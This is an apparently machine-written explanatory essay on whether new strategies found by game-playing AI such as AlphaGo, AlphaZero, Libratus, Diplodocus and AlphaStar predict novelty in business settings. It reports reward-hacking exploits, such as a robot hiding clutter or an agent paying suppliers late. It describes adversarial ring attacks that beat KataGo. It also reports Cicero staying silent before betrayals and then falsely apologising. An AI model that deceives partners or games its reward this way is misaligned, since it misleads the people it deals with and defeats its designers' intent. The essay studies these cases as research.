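# Does novelty found by game-playing AI predict novelty in economic settings?

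## What counts as a new strategy, and what would it mean for games to predict one?

Computer programs that learn to play games have repeatedly found strong strategies that expert human players did not use. The best-known case is from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that commentators first took it for a mistake. Other programs have reached expert level at chess, poker, Diplomacy and StarCraft. Companies now use related methods to order stock, set prices, bid for advertising and run small businesses, which raises the question of whether to expect similar surprises there.

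DeepMind's co-founder, Hassabis (2026), thinks Move 37 pointed well beyond games. In *From games to biology and beyond*, he writes that AlphaGo's win heralded the modern era of AI and connects it to results in biology and mathematics. But he calls Move 37 only a "glimpse", because AlphaGo came up with a strategy for an existing game, and true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go. His examples come almost entirely from science, so reading Move 37 as a forecast about supply chains or prices goes further than he does.

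### Learning by trial and error

Most of these programs use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward over time. In noughts and crosses, for example, the agent observes the board and picks an empty square. At the end of the game it gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In this game the policy could be a table with one row for each of the few thousand possible positions, giving the chance of playing each square. The chances start out equal. After every game, training raises the chances of the moves that led to a win and lowers the chances of those that led to a loss. Go has about 10^170 positions, too many for a table, so a neural network calculates the chances from the position instead.

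In self-play, an agent plays against a copy or past version of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The agent can also practise without real consequences by using a simulator as the board. A simulator is a program that computes what would follow from an action, and one for noughts and crosses needs only a few lines of code to do this without error. According to Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, AlphaGo first studied 160,000 games by professional players and then played millions against earlier versions of itself.

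### New to whom?

An agent that starts tic-tac-toe with random play soon works out how to block a line of two, a move most children already know. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. For strategies, a standard between these two is more useful. A strategy is novel if it is effective and the relevant experts did not use or recommend it before the agent used it. If people already knew the strategy, or it already appeared in theory, and the agent reached it unaided, it is a rediscovery.

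One training run can both rediscover known strategies and produce new ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an interview in which David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, describes such a run. Over 40 days AlphaGo Zero, a successor that saw no human games, arrived at the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries. It then dropped some of them for sequences of its own.

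Whether a strategy counts as new can depend on which experts it is compared with. Suppose a retailer's agent beats the retailer's own buyers by using an ordering rule that has been in textbooks for decades. The retailer benefits, but the agent has rediscovered a known rule. A comparison with the incumbent policy, the method the firm already used, cannot show whether a strategy is new or rediscovered.

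Some surprising strategies are exploits, which raise the measured reward in a way the designers did not intend and would reject. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for how little clutter is visible and therefore hides things in the wrong cabinets. The same search process produces exploits and discoveries, and we can tell them apart only by judging what the designers wanted. This is trivial in Go, where everybody wants a legal win. It is harder in business, where an agent rewarded for quarterly profit might raise it by paying suppliers late.

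### Measuring novelty

The most direct measure of novelty is rarity, meaning how improbable the agent's move is under a model of how experts play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced one such model for chess, called Maia, a set of nine networks trained on online games. Each network predicts the moves of people at one skill level, whether or not those moves are good. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extended the idea from moves to concepts, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal space, then tried to reconstruct it from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and, separately, from patterns in 17,184 positions from human games. They counted a concept as new only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error, however many patterns they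 used.

Rarity alone means little, though, because in a game as large as Go, almost every game soon becomes unprecedented. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. In each game, they marked the first move that made the sequence of play new. More than half of these moves came before move 10, and by move 21, 99% of openings were unprecedented.

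Judging a new strategy also requires measuring how much it improves performance. Shin and colleagues scored each move with KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by comparing the player's chance of winning after the move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. Before programs overtook people in 2016 and 2017, unprecedented moves scored about 0.61 points lower on the resulting index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points. Departing from known play was therefore a mistake on average for most of the period studied, which is some reason not to treat an agent's unusual behavior as an improvement without measuring its results.

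A third measure is whether experts later adopt the strategy, since a professional who copies a move risks her own results. Shin and colleagues found that professionals left known sequences earlier in the game once strong programs existed. This held even for new moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, so memorising the machine's moves cannot fully explain the change. I expect adoption to work less well as a measure in business, where a firm with a profitable new policy has a reason to hide it from anyone who might copy it.

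Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, propose a single score for creativity. They multiply newness, value and surprise, each raised to a power fitted to the domain, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. A keyboard with its letters rearranged is new and may be useful, but it scores zero because anyone could have foreseen that such arrangements exist. For chess, they took value from the engine Stockfish and measured surprise as the distance between a move and the average of what people had played in the same position. They tested the formula on 639 moves whose creativity annotators had discussed. The best version scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a weak result for a game with four centuries of records and an excellent measure of value. Pricing and purchasing have neither, so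 claims of novelty there will have to rest on cruder evidence, such as a measured gain over a named method and a specialist's judgment that nobody had done it that way before.

### Closed games and open-ended environments

Go is a closed game, meaning that it has fixed rules, a fixed set of legal actions, an exact simulator and an undisputed score. Poker is closed too, although its hidden cards make it partially observable, which means the agent sees only part of what determines the outcome. A Texas hold'em player who has looked at her own two cards knows that her opponent holds one of 1,225 other pairs. A simulator can deal each of those pairs as often as training requires, and the score is the number of chips won or lost. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists poker with chess and Go among the tasks that RL mastered in simulators.

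In an open-ended environment the rules, participants, products and possible actions can change, and no complete simulator exists. A shopkeeper wondering what a rival will do next month has no complete list of possibilities to work from. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) starts from a related distinction, Savage's between small worlds and big ones. A big world is a problem whose possible states are hard even to set out, and the paper measures bigness by how complex the problem is relative to the mind that faces it. Go is a big world for any human by that measure, but it is a closed environment, so a problem can be big without being open-ended.

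Games and business problems overlap in how open they are. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a space game whose thousands of players run their own economy, and a sister game, EVE Frontier, whose rules can change. By contrast, a warehouse model with fixed costs and a known pattern of demand is effectively a closed game. Even a small rule change can matter. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) describes deep RL agents with superhuman game scores as particularly prone to fail when their environment's mechanics change. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) gives the example of a player who meets "house rules". In both papers, "novelty" means a change the agent must cope with, not a new strategy it produces.

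"Open-ended" has a second meaning. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended if it produces a series of outputs that are both novel and learnable to an observer who tries to predict them. The outputs are novel if, however much the observer has seen, some later output is always harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the series makes any given later output easier to predict. Random static on a television isn't novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise there is nothing left to discover. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

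AlphaGo's successive policies pass both tests. People could study one version, improve, and still lose to a later one. AlphaGo was therefore an open-ended system, even though Go is a closed game. Hughes and colleagues add that the rules of Go kept the search manageable, and that people could learn from the results largely because humans had invented the game. A pricing policy that makes ten thousand tiny adjustments a day might be new and profitable without people being able to learn anything from it.

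Boden describes three ways that new ideas arise. Combination joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploration searches a space with fixed rules, and transformation changes one of those rules, which makes ideas possible that were not possible before. AlphaGo seems to have explored, since it never changed a rule of Go. Halina argues that it was transformational, because the space that matters is the players' shared way of thinking, including proverbs such as the one that calls the second line "the route to defeat". Both descriptions seem right, but they refer to different spaces. Hassabis's test of inventing a game requires new rules, which an agent in a closed game cannot make. A business can change its product, its contracts or the market it sells in, and closed games have not tested whether an AI can make changes like these.

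### What "predict" could mean

The most literal reading is that the trained system itself carries over from games to economic settings. AlphaGo could not do this. Halina points out that it could not play Tibetan Go, which differs from the standard game by a bonus for holding all four corners and which human players pick up easily. Nor could it take in a purchasing ledger, because its input is a stack of 19-by-19 grids. Large language models have made this reading worth testing again, because the same model can play a game and run a shop through text. A direct test would compare the same model with and without game training on economic tasks.

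A more plausible reading is that the method carries over and the agent learns from scratch. AlphaZero's developers did this when they retrained one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes what makes a problem suitable: an enormous space of combinations, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective. Some of the usual success stories support this reading less than they seem to. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had already worked out, rather than through self-play. AlphaProof, which proves theorems, is much closer to AlphaGo, but it trained against a formal proof checker, so the method moved from one closed environment to another.

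Silver and Sutton write that agents of the simulator era "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems. They expect later agents to do so by learning continually from real consequences, with profit and sales among the possible rewards. Field trials against an incumbent policy would help test this. A higher profit would show that the method works, but an agent can also win by applying a familiar rule more consistently than tired people do. To tell whether the agent found a new strategy, researchers would also have to examine what its policy does.

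The loosest reading of "predict" is statistical, meaning that success in one kind of domain raises the odds of success in another. Testing this requires counting all attempts, including those that produced nothing surprising. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes of AI behaviour chosen for being surprising, so the collection shows what can happen but gives very little evidence of how often. Comparing games is a better test, because some resemble markets more than others. If agents found fewer new strategies in games with hidden information, several players and partly shared interests than they did in Go, that would lower the odds of finding them in markets.

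## What did Go and chess programs find that people had missed?

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it toward the edge of the board. Go players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that his coworker narrating the match paused, then said he wouldn't expect the move in a human game. David Silver credits the stone with winning the game, though a single game can't show how much one stone contributed. AlphaGo's design is firmer evidence of how a program could come to prefer a move that people almost never play.

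### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five months before the Lee Sedol match. This version combined two kinds of neural network with a search through possible continuations.

The policy network supplied candidate moves. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, a site where people play online, to predict the expert's next move. The move it rated most likely matched the expert's in 57% of positions outside its training data. A second version, trained further through self-play, beat the first in more than 80% of their games.

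The value network estimated who would win from a given position. The researchers trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the self-play version played against itself. They had first tried human games, but the network memorised the results of those games instead of learning to judge positions.

In each of many simulations, AlphaGo started from the current position and followed a line of moves and replies until it reached a position it had not yet examined. It scored that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout to the end of the game, then added the score to the running average of every move along the line. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often. The version that averaged the estimate and the playout won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them.

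At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest total of:

value + c × prior × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

The value is the move's average score so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The prior is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. "All visits" counts the simulations that have tried any move from this position. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for exploring, which is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits the move more often, so in the long run the choice depends on the value.

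Suppose only two moves are available. The familiar move has a prior of 0.9999 and leads to an even game, so its value is 0. The unusual move has a prior of 0.0001 but a value of 0.10, which means a 55% chance of winning. Suppose also that c is 5 and that untried moves are given a value of 0.

| Simulations so far | Visits, familiar move | Visits, odd move | Total, familiar move | Total, odd move |
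| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| about 10,000 | about 10,000 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| about 10,001 | about 10,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| about 20,001 | about 10,000 | about 10,001 | 0.071 | 0.100 |

The familiar move has the higher total for roughly the first 10,000 simulations, so it gets all of them. By then its bonus has fallen to the level of the odd move's, and the search tries the odd move once. That visit returns a value of 0.10, and the odd move then gets every simulation for a long time. After about 20,000 simulations, the odd move has more visits than the familiar one, so AlphaGo would play it.

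The example assumes that every evaluation returns the true value. In a real search, further visits to a move also explore the opponent's replies, so an odd move keeps its high value only if it still works against the best replies the search can find.

A low prior therefore delays a move but doesn't rule it out. If the search had stopped at 15,000 simulations, AlphaGo would have played the familiar move. If the familiar move had been worth 0.10 and the odd one 0.20, the search would have first tried the odd move only after about 58,000 simulations.

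The figure usually given for Move 37 is 1 in 10,000, which is a neural network's estimate of the chance that a human expert would play the move in that position. It doesn't measure how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to find it. The network's top choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time, but that is little evidence of how accurate its estimates are for very rare moves.

Silver and colleagues found that the network trained on human games worked better for suggesting moves in AlphaGo's search than the stronger self-play version. They presume this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best move. Self-play games worked better for training the value network, which evaluates positions. AlphaGo therefore used human games to learn which moves to suggest and relied on its own games for much of its evaluation.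 A move like Move 37 can result when the suggestions and evaluations rate a move differently and the search runs long enough to test it.

### From standard sequences to new ones

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the human suggestions and tried to train AlphaGo Zero to superhuman play from a blank slate. In this style of training, the results of each search train the policy network to give more probability to the moves that ranked highest, and the result of each finished game corrects the value estimates. If an unusual move ranks highest in one search, it starts later searches with a higher prior, so small discoveries can build on each other.

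AlphaGo Zero first learned much of what people already knew about Go. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, list opening play, endgames and capturing races among the things it learned from first principles. It sometimes learned things in a different order from people. Ladders, capturing sequences that can zigzag across the whole board, are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

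AlphaGo Zero learned some standard corner sequences, or joseki, that it later dropped. Silver mentions one of these, the knight's move pincer, for which the program found a variation that people did not know. He says professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences and use them in top competition. According to Google DeepMind (2017), after 40 days of training the program was stronger than AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

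In one respect this is better evidence of discovery than Move 37, because AlphaGo Zero found and used these human sequences before switching to others while it was still getting stronger. A program that never plays a human sequence may have failed to find it. Silver was recalling this in an interview, though, and he does not say how many of the sequences the program kept or how much each replacement improved its play.

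### New ideas in chess

New ideas were harder to find in chess, because people had been studying it with very strong programs for years before AlphaZero. Much of what AlphaZero learned was again already known to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the trained network, although it had never seen a human game.

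In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have. They compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with weaker lines from the same search, then looked for a direction in the network's internal space along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the weaker ones at every step.

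Many such directions capture nothing useful, so the researchers tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from them. This version agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the test positions. The researchers trained it on examples of a concept and tested it on new examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty test, which compares AlphaZero's games with human ones, removed 27.1% of the rest.

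One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where White moves a bishop to g5, a pawn attacks it, and the bishop retreats to e3. A grandmaster shown the position made the natural move, bishop to e3 at once. Going to g5 first draws Black's pawn to h6, which weakens the cover around Black's king. A few moves later White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. The exchange leaves White better off if the pawn is on h6, but losing if it isn't. Players already knew how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, so the new part is the combination and the kind of position in which it works.

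The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

All four improved. Three went from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

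Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. Puzzle difficulty varied, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers also trained the weaker copy of AlphaZero on random positions as a comparison, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average imply a standard error of at least about 0.3, if calculated across concepts in the usual way. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

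### Did professionals learn from the programs?

The test in Go is much larger. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to score professional games. A move's quality score is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gave up, and KataGo estimated that loss by simulating 10,000 game patterns per move. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the move number of its first unprecedented move.

Move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply, by about 0.60 points for ordinary moves and about 1.11 for unprecedented ones. Novelty also jumped, after declining for decades as the growing record of past games left fewer openings untried.

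Memorising the programs' moves cannot fully explain the rise in quality either. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, among moves 21 to 50, and among replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. To test novelty further, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record and dated them just before the change, so that copying them would not count as novel. Adding these moves barely changed the rise in novelty.

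These results compare play before and after strong programs arrived, and other things may have changed in the same years. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs made players more inventive and whether inventiveness then improved their play. Using KataGo to rate moves is also circular, because professionals study with similar programs. A player who learns to choose the moves those programs rate highly will score well even where the ratings are wrong.

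*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from 2014 to 2020. On average, each move lowered the player's chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Play did not improve meaningfully after March 2016, when professionals could see only AlphaGo's moves, but it improved after October 2017, when open-source programs such as Leela Zero let them see winning chances and planned replies for any position.

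The researchers conclude that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its actions. But the open-source programs also gave professionals a superhuman practice partner, and the timing fits both explanations. Either way, professionals seem to have learned little from watching AlphaGo play moves like Move 37 until they could analyze such moves with a program.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman program

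A program can teach professionals and still lose to a very bad player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an agent solely to beat KataGo. The agent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attack the researchers found gets KataGo to pass too early. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game, and it wins under the scoring rules that computer Go uses. It trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Many players would say it won on a technicality, so the researchers blocked early passes and trained another attacker.

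The second attacker wins by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it when KataGo fails to save it in time. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, but human experts can copy its method by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

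AlphaGo's selection rule may explain why extra search helps only partly, since KataGo searches in a similar way. Search can still find a good move with a low prior, because a few visits return a high value. But if the value network wrongly rates the ring as safe, more visits repeat the mistake until the search looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

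- **Practice positions.** KataGo's developer had begun starting a small fraction of self-play games from positions with vulnerable rings. This stopped the original attacker, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 visits per move.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42% of games at the same level of search. It had used about a quarter of the defender's training compute.
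- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches and so might misjudge a large ring. The researchers built a program around a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it still lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

Most of the reliable new attacks again used rings, with variations that would make little difference to a human defender. The exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

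As of June 2024, these defences made attacks harder, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider variety of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it.

The attacks do little to discredit AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, which professionals play against opponents who have every reason to look for a refutation. But the attacks do show that a program can find brilliant new moves and still miss simple ones. KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, yet it could not handle a threat that people can easily explain to a novice. Self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring threats that those copies never make. An attacker with a different goal found the weakness using far less computing than KataGo's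 training.

The ring attack is in some sense a novel strategy, since it is legal, it wins, and experts were not using it before. But it works against particular programs and fails against ordinary amateurs, so whether a strategy is effective depends on the opponent. A business that tested a learned policy only against its rivals' past behaviour would face the same problem. Good average results in such a test would not show how the policy would fare against a rival deliberately looking for its weaknesses.

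## What did agents find in poker, Diplomacy and StarCraft, where information is hidden?

A Go program can look for the best move in a position and play it every time. That fails in poker, because opponents learn to fold to a player who bets only with strong hands. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, explain that the value of an action in such a game depends on how often the player takes it. A poker program therefore has to find a good mixture of actions for each situation. It can produce a new strategy by making a familiar bet with a different mixture of hands.

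### Learning from regret

Brown and Sandholm built Libratus, which plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and Pluribus, which plays the six-player game. Both learned through counterfactual regret minimization, a form of self-play that starts with random actions. After each simulated hand, the program computes what the other available actions would have earned at each of one player's decisions. An action's regret is the total, over all hands so far, of how much more it would have earned than the player's mixture of actions earned on average. In the basic version, the program chooses each action in the next hand with probability proportional to its regret and never chooses actions with negative regret.

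Suppose that each player has put $100 into the pot and the opponent bets $200 on the last round. Folding loses $100. Calling wins $300 if the opponent is bluffing and loses $300 otherwise. The program starts by calling half the time, and then simulates three hands:

| Simulated hand | Opponent has | Chance of calling | Average result | Fold's regret afterwards | Call's regret afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
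| 1 | a bluff | 50% | +$100 | −200 | +200 |
| 2 | a strong hand | 100% | −$300 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | a strong hand | 100% | −$300 | +200 | +200 |

In hand 1, calling would have earned $200 more than the average and folding $200 less, so the program always calls in hand 2. Calling loses $300 in both hands 2 and 3, and folding would have saved $200 each time. After hand 3 the regrets are equal, so the program goes back to calling half the time. All three hands update the same two regrets, because a player facing the bet could not tell the bluff from the strong hands.

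In real training the opponent learns too, and bluffs more when the agent rarely calls. Both strategies swing back and forth, but in two-player poker their averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

No-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for a table of regrets. Libratus therefore treated similar hands as identical and considered only some bet sizes, which gave it a rough strategy for the whole game. From the third betting round on, it solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail. Without this step, Libratus played about evenly with Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. With it, Libratus won by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes.)

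Dharna and colleagues call Libratus "neural-network-based", which appears to be a mistake. Brown and Sandholm describe no neural network in Libratus and mention one only in DeepStack, a rival program. So any discoveries Libratus made seem not to have involved deep learning.

### Bets that professionals avoided

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in two-player poker. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand and beat each professional individually. Each evening, the professionals received a log of the cards Libratus had held, most of which they would not normally have seen. Libratus improved overnight by computing replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that its strategy covered poorly. Its training used no human games, but the professionals' bets determined which gaps in its strategy it repaired.

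Professionals remembered Libratus for its overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Brown says that with $100 in the pot, people would usually bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000.

Some arithmetic shows why this can work. If the pot is P and the bet is B, a bluff wins P when the opponent folds and loses B when the opponent calls, so bluffing breaks even when the opponent calls P/(P + B) of the time. Calling wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand, so it breaks even when bluffs make up B/(P + 2B) of the bets. The table applies these formulas to a $100 pot. Its last column assumes the bettor has an unbeatable hand a quarter of the time and a worthless one otherwise.

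| Bet into a $100 pot | How often the opponent should call | Share of bets that should be bluffs | Bettor's average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 66.7% | 25.0% | $33.30 |
| $100 | 50.0% | 33.3% | $37.50 |
| $150 | 40.0% | 37.5% | $40.00 |
| $10,000 | 1.0% | 49.8% | $49.80 |

A bigger bet lets the bettor bluff more often without making it profitable to call, so the bettor takes more of the pot. But mistakes also cost more. If the share of bets that are bluffs is ten percentage points too high, an opponent who calls gains an average of $30 against the $100 bet and $2,010 against the $10,000 bet. The example assumes that the opponent never holds the better hand, but in real poker the opponent sometimes does, and the bettor then loses $10,000 trying to win $100.

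This fits Brown's account, in which strong players had ignored large overbets because they associated them with bad players who go all-in for no reason. Brown says that the professionals left the match intending to overbet more, and that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. That would make overbetting a novel strategy by the standard of expert practice, although the evidence is the recollection of the program's own developer. Libratus probably did not invent the bet sizes, because Brown and Sandholm gave it a menu of mostly fractions and multiples of the pot that earlier programs had used. It worked out when to use them and with which hands.

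Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested Pluribus at tables with five professionals. Over 10,000 hands, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. This is much weaker evidence than the Libratus match. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Computing the program's basic strategy would have cost about $144 at then-current cloud prices.

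Pluribus rediscovered some of what professionals already believed. Early in training it tried limping, which means entering a hand by just matching the big blind. It gradually stopped limping except in the one seat where professionals also accept it. But it made far more "donk bets" than professionals do. A donk bet is a bet that opens a round, made by a player who ended the previous round with a call, and most people consider it a weak play. These results don't show how much the donk bets earned.

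Two professionals who played Pluribus described its strength differently in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). Michael Gagliano saw several plays "that humans simply are not making at all", especially in its bet sizes. Darren Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions perfectly at random, which people try to do but can't do consistently. If Elias is right, much of Pluribus's winning margin came from applying a known idea better than people can.

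### Diplomacy and the habits of allies

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Everyone can see the whole board, but players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so no one knows what the others are about to do. Players need allies, although only one can win outright. In the version without negotiation, often called gunboat, they can signal only through their moves.

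*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament of no-press Diplomacy, with one program and six people in each game. One program, DORA, had learned entirely from self-play and was superhuman at a two-player form of Diplomacy. In the seven-player tournament it scored 13%, slightly less than an equal share, and ranked 32nd of 43. Three experts reviewed its games without knowing which program had played them. One called its opening as Russia "bonkers" and complained that it attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally. Much of DORA's play was new in the sense that no expert would recommend it, but it wasn't effective.

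DORA had learned to cooperate with copies of itself, and people have different habits. Its successor, Diplodocus, also learned through self-play, but with a penalty for departing from a network that imitated human players. In simplified form, the chance of a move is proportional to:

human chance × e^(value / λ)

The probability of a human playing the move comes from the imitating network, the value is the expected score, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people play an odd move 1% of the time and a familiar one 99% of the time, and the odd move raises the expected score by 0.05. The program then plays the odd move 1.6% of the time if λ is 0.1, 60% of the time if λ is 0.01, and almost always if λ is 0.0001. Diplodocus's planning uses a λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 for each player, but after the first turn it picks its own moves with λ set to 0.0001. It therefore models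 the other players as behaving roughly like humans, but will play a very unusual move itself for a small gain.

Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% in the tournament and ranked first and third. The standard errors were 4 points, so these results don't show that they were better than the best people. The effect of the penalty is clearer in tests against a fixed set of mostly human-like programs, where Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and DORA scored 13%. A program that started from human play but trained without the penalty scored only 15%, so human data helped much more when the penalty kept the program close to human play throughout training.

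Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop a related program, described Diplodocus's most surprising strategies to Dharna and colleagues. Players of Germany traditionally rely on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking from the west. Most French players left Germany alone because they didn't see its fleets as a threat. In another game, Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

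Zijlstra adopted a milder version of this. When under attack, he now pushes toward safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of prioritizing his home centers. He suspects the full German opening would raise his average score, but he won't play it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Diplodocus's training rewarded only the average score, so it gave no extra penalty for losing such games.

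The three reviewers in Bakhtin and colleagues' study disagreed about the version with the weaker training penalty. One called it exceptional, though too aggressive for tournaments. Another thought some of its moves were "outright stronger" than a human's. The third called it very weak because it kept abandoning its position for adventures that usually failed, and cited a game in which England ended up in Portugal. Each reviewer saw only seven games by each program, and no two saw the same games, so luck may explain part of the disagreement.

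Zijlstra worked on Cicero, which plays the full game and negotiates in English. Its messages had to match its plans, and a filter removed any that would hurt its position. When it was about to betray someone, the filter could block every honest message, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time. People frequently accepted this and kept working with it, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them twice.

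Zijlstra attributes Cicero's silences to two rules that its developers imposed, whereas Dharna and colleagues count them as something Cicero learned to exploit. Zijlstra presumes that the apology came from human games, where players often say the same thing after a silence. Cicero therefore seems weaker evidence of invention than Diplodocus's fleets. The false apology is also close to an exploit, because it defeated the purpose of a rule meant to keep Cicero's messages honest.

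### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A player sees an enemy unit only when it is near one of the player's own. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chose from about 10^26 possible actions at each step and took thousands of steps before finding out whether it had won.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why trial and error alone has trouble finding new strategies in a game like StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them. It would have to find a long and precise sequence of actions by chance before aircraft became useful.

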